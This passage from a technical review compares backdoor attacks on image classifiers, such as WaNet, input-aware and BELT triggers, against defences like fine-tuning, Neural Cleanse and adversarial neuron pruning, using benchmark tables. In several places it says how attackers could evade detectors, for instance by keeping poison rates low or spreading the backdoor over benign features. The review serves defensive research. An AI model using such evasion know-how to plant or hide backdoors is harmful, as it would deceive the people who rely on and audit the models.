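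The benchmark doesn't show whether these networks ignore near-copies of their triggers, because it doesn't measure the false trigger rate. It reports clean accuracy, attack success and robust accuracy (the share of triggered images that still get their true label). A model could score well on all three even if every near-copy of its trigger activated the backdoor.

### Removing the backdoors

The next table shows attack success on PreAct-ResNet18 after each defence, first at a 10% poison rate and then at 5%. The defender has 5% of the clean training data.

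| Defence | BadNets | Blended picture | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.03% / 88.74% | 99.92% / 99.61% | 98.26% / 90.20% | 89.73% / 85.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.48% / 4.49% | 96.11% / 98.78% | 1.72% / 89.34% | 17.10% / 31.32% |
| Fine-Pruning | 57.13% / 17.47% | 99.26% / 98.87% | 0.04% / 52.74% | 1.09% / 26.10% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.27% / 1.17% | 99.92% / 99.61% | 0.76% / 90.20% | 7.53% / 85.50% |
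| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.73% / 0.34% | 2.19% / 11.98% | 1.64% / 2.22% | 0.43% / 0.57% |

In this benchmark, Neural Cleanse first tests whether a model has a backdoor and repairs only the models it flags, so an unchanged figure means that it did not detect the backdoor. It detected BadNets at all four poison rates from 10% to 0.5%. It detected the input-aware attack only at 10%, although Nguyen and Tran had reported that Neural Cleanse failed at that rate. On VGG-19, by contrast, it missed the input-aware attack at 10% but detected it at 5% and 1%. When Wu and colleagues repeated their runs with five random seeds, they found the detection step "very unstable". Cross-trigger examples evidently make Neural Cleanse unreliable, but a defender who runs it several times may still find the backdoor.

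Fine-Pruning, including its fine-tuning step, almost eliminated both the input-aware and the WaNet backdoors at 10%, much as it removed the input-aware one in the LOTUS tests. Afterwards, the network gave the attacker's label to only 0.04% of images with an input-aware trigger, but the trigger still caused errors, and the network classified only 44.54% of these images correctly.

Fine-tuning removed the input-aware backdoor at a poison rate of 10% but had almost no effect at 5%. At 0.5%, it raised attack success from 56.06% to 75.64%. The 2024 edition offers an explanation based on results for a different attack. A network trained on few poisoned images fits the clean images almost perfectly, so further training on clean images barely changes its weights. For that attack, accuracy on the fine-tuning images was already 99% at a poison rate of 5%, compared with 92% at 10%. A lower poison rate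 can therefore make a backdoor harder to remove, provided that the network has learned it.

Adversarial neuron pruning was the most effective of these defences. It perturbs neurons' weights to cause errors and deletes the most sensitive neurons, without looking for a trigger. Clean accuracy barely changed for the input-aware model but fell by about five points for WaNet. The defence's effectiveness also depends on the network design. It left the input-aware backdoor's success rate on MobileNet unchanged at 89.17%, and it doesn't suit VGG-19 without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations.

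The blended picture was harder to remove than either attack with negative examples, and it uses none. Only adversarial neuron pruning had much effect on it. The 2024 edition reached a similar conclusion with 12 attacks and 16 defences, using a score that combines the drop in attack success with the loss of clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

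A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. At a poison rate of 5%, adversarial neuron pruning scores 0.94 against the input-aware attack and fine-tuning scores 0.50. Most defences scored low against the blended attack on all four datasets but well against BadNets. Some of the resistance that the WaNet paper attributes to noise mode may therefore come from using a trigger that covers the whole image.

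The 2024 edition also measured how sensitive backdoored networks are to changes in their weights, using the loss's steepest curvature in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). For the input-aware attack and WaNet, the loss on triggered images was very sharply curved, so small changes to the weights can break the backdoor. This fits the success of adversarial neuron pruning. Negative examples aren't clearly the cause, because the loss was also very sharply curved for BadNets, which doesn't use them.

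WaNet's loss was also sharp on clean images, where the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian was 176.2. Moving the weights by 0.1 along the corresponding eigenvector raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 176.2 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.88$. Learning to tell one warp from another seems to have affected the network's ordinary task, even though clean accuracy fell only slightly.

### Imitations of ordinary triggers

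Wu and colleagues tested imitations of the trigger, but on attacks without negative examples. When a model was trained with a faint blended picture as the trigger, stronger versions of the picture also activated the backdoor. Weaker versions did not easily activate it in a model trained on a strong version. This roughly matches the toy gate's prediction, since its threshold lies between no trigger and the strength used in training.

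They also tested the attack that hides a string in each image, which Qiu and colleagues call ISSBA. The backdoor was likely to fire on many other strings of the same length. Qiu and colleagues had given this attack the highest exclusivity score of the four plain attacks on CIFAR-10, but that score is based on changes to the pixels, not to the string. Wu and colleagues note that firing on other strings weakens ownership claims, as near-keys do for fingerprints in language models.

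To test patch triggers, the 2024 edition moved the BadNets square to other positions. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the square in the top left corner also fired with it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. Across the tested attacks, backdoors responded to a wider range of triggers as the poison rate rose, which gives an attacker another reason to keep that rate low.

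### Searching the network's features

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) moves the search for a trigger from the image to the network's internal features. It assumes that triggered inputs share certain feature values whatever picture they carry. With $a$ for the features of an input, a mask $m$ that selects some of them and a pattern $t$ that gives their values, triggered inputs should lie close to the hyperplane

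$$H = \{a \mid m \odot a = m \odot t\},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Suppose there are four features, the mask selects the second and fourth, and the pattern sets them to 6 and 2. Any input whose second feature is 6 and whose fourth is 2 lies on $H$, whatever its other features are.

For each possible target class, the method looks for a function that transforms clean images so that their features lie near such a hyperplane. It alternates between adjusting this function and adjusting the mask, and limits the mask's size. Because the function can change the whole image, it can in principle imitate a warp, which Neural Cleanse's overlays can't. Real activations never match exactly, so the method tolerates some deviation from $H$.

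Karayalçin and colleagues' experiments support the assumption for WaNet, since removing a single direction from the weights mostly stopped its backdoor from firing. The input-aware attack is a harder case because the function has to produce a different matching trigger for each image. TaCT may be harder still, for the same reason that it evades Neural Cleanse.

BTI-DBF (Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the features that the network uses for its ordinary task. It first looks for a mask $m$ that separates benign features from backdoor features. With $g(x)$ for the features of a clean image $x$ and $f_L$ for the layer that turns features into a prediction, it solves

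$$\min_m\; \ell\big(f_L(g(x) \odot m),\, y\big) - \ell\big(f_L(g(x) \odot (1-m)),\, y\big).$$

The network should classify clean images correctly using the features inside the mask, but not using those outside it. The method then looks for a change to the image that moves the backdoor features as far as possible while leaving the benign features unchanged. It needs no assumption about the trigger's size or shape.

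According to *BAN*, the first step can fail because nothing limits the mask, so the search can lower the objective by growing the mask until it includes every feature. The part outside the mask is then zero for every image, which leaves the second step no backdoor features to move. *BAN* replaces the first step with one that constrains the mask. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by spreading the backdoor over features that the network also needs for clean images, as BELT's centre loss may do.

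*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels is active in the same places. If two channels both have the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions in an image, the sum of their products is 2. If the second channel has 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the sum is 0, although each channel's average is unchanged. A detector that uses only averages would miss this difference, which does appear in the Gram matrix.

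Beatrix's comparison doesn't depend on recovering a trigger, so teaching the network to ignore near-copies of its trigger doesn't directly protect against this comparison. BackdoorBench classes Beatrix as a filter for training data that also uses some clean images, but someone who has only the finished model could apply the same comparison to inputs as they arrive.

### Where the attacks stand now

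The detectors from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections find most WaNet models at a poison rate of 10%. These results and the pruning results make WaNet a weak choice against a well-equipped defender. At rates low enough to hide the data from a filter, its backdoor often doesn't form. The input-aware attack is easier to learn and harder to remove by fine-tuning, but adversarial neuron pruning still removed it on PreAct-ResNet18 without reducing accuracy.

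The evidence on the adaptive attacks conflicts more, and the poison rate probably explains much of the disagreement. In one example from the 2024 edition, a filter isolates the 500 training images that the network learns fastest. At a 5% poison rate, none of the 500 were poisoned, and at 10% all of them were. The SCR tests used higher poison rates than Qi and colleagues did, so they narrow the original claim about stealth but don't refute it.

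BackdoorBench now implements BELT, but its written analysis includes no results for it. Qiu and colleagues tested seven defences, but not feature-space inversion or Gram-matrix comparison. Both would be informative tests, especially of the centre loss, which acts directly on the features.

Another useful test would be how easily a network learns BELT when the trigger is small. On CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 99.98% with about 250 triggered images and as many decoys. In BackdoorBench, BadNets reached only 50.06% with 250 triggered images and no decoys. Qiu and colleagues' patch covers 36 pixels, while the benchmark's covers 9. In the benchmark's test of patch sizes, BadNets reached 64.61% with a single pixel and 95.03% with the 3 by 3 square. The large patch may have let BELT add decoys without losing attack success, and a smaller one might not.
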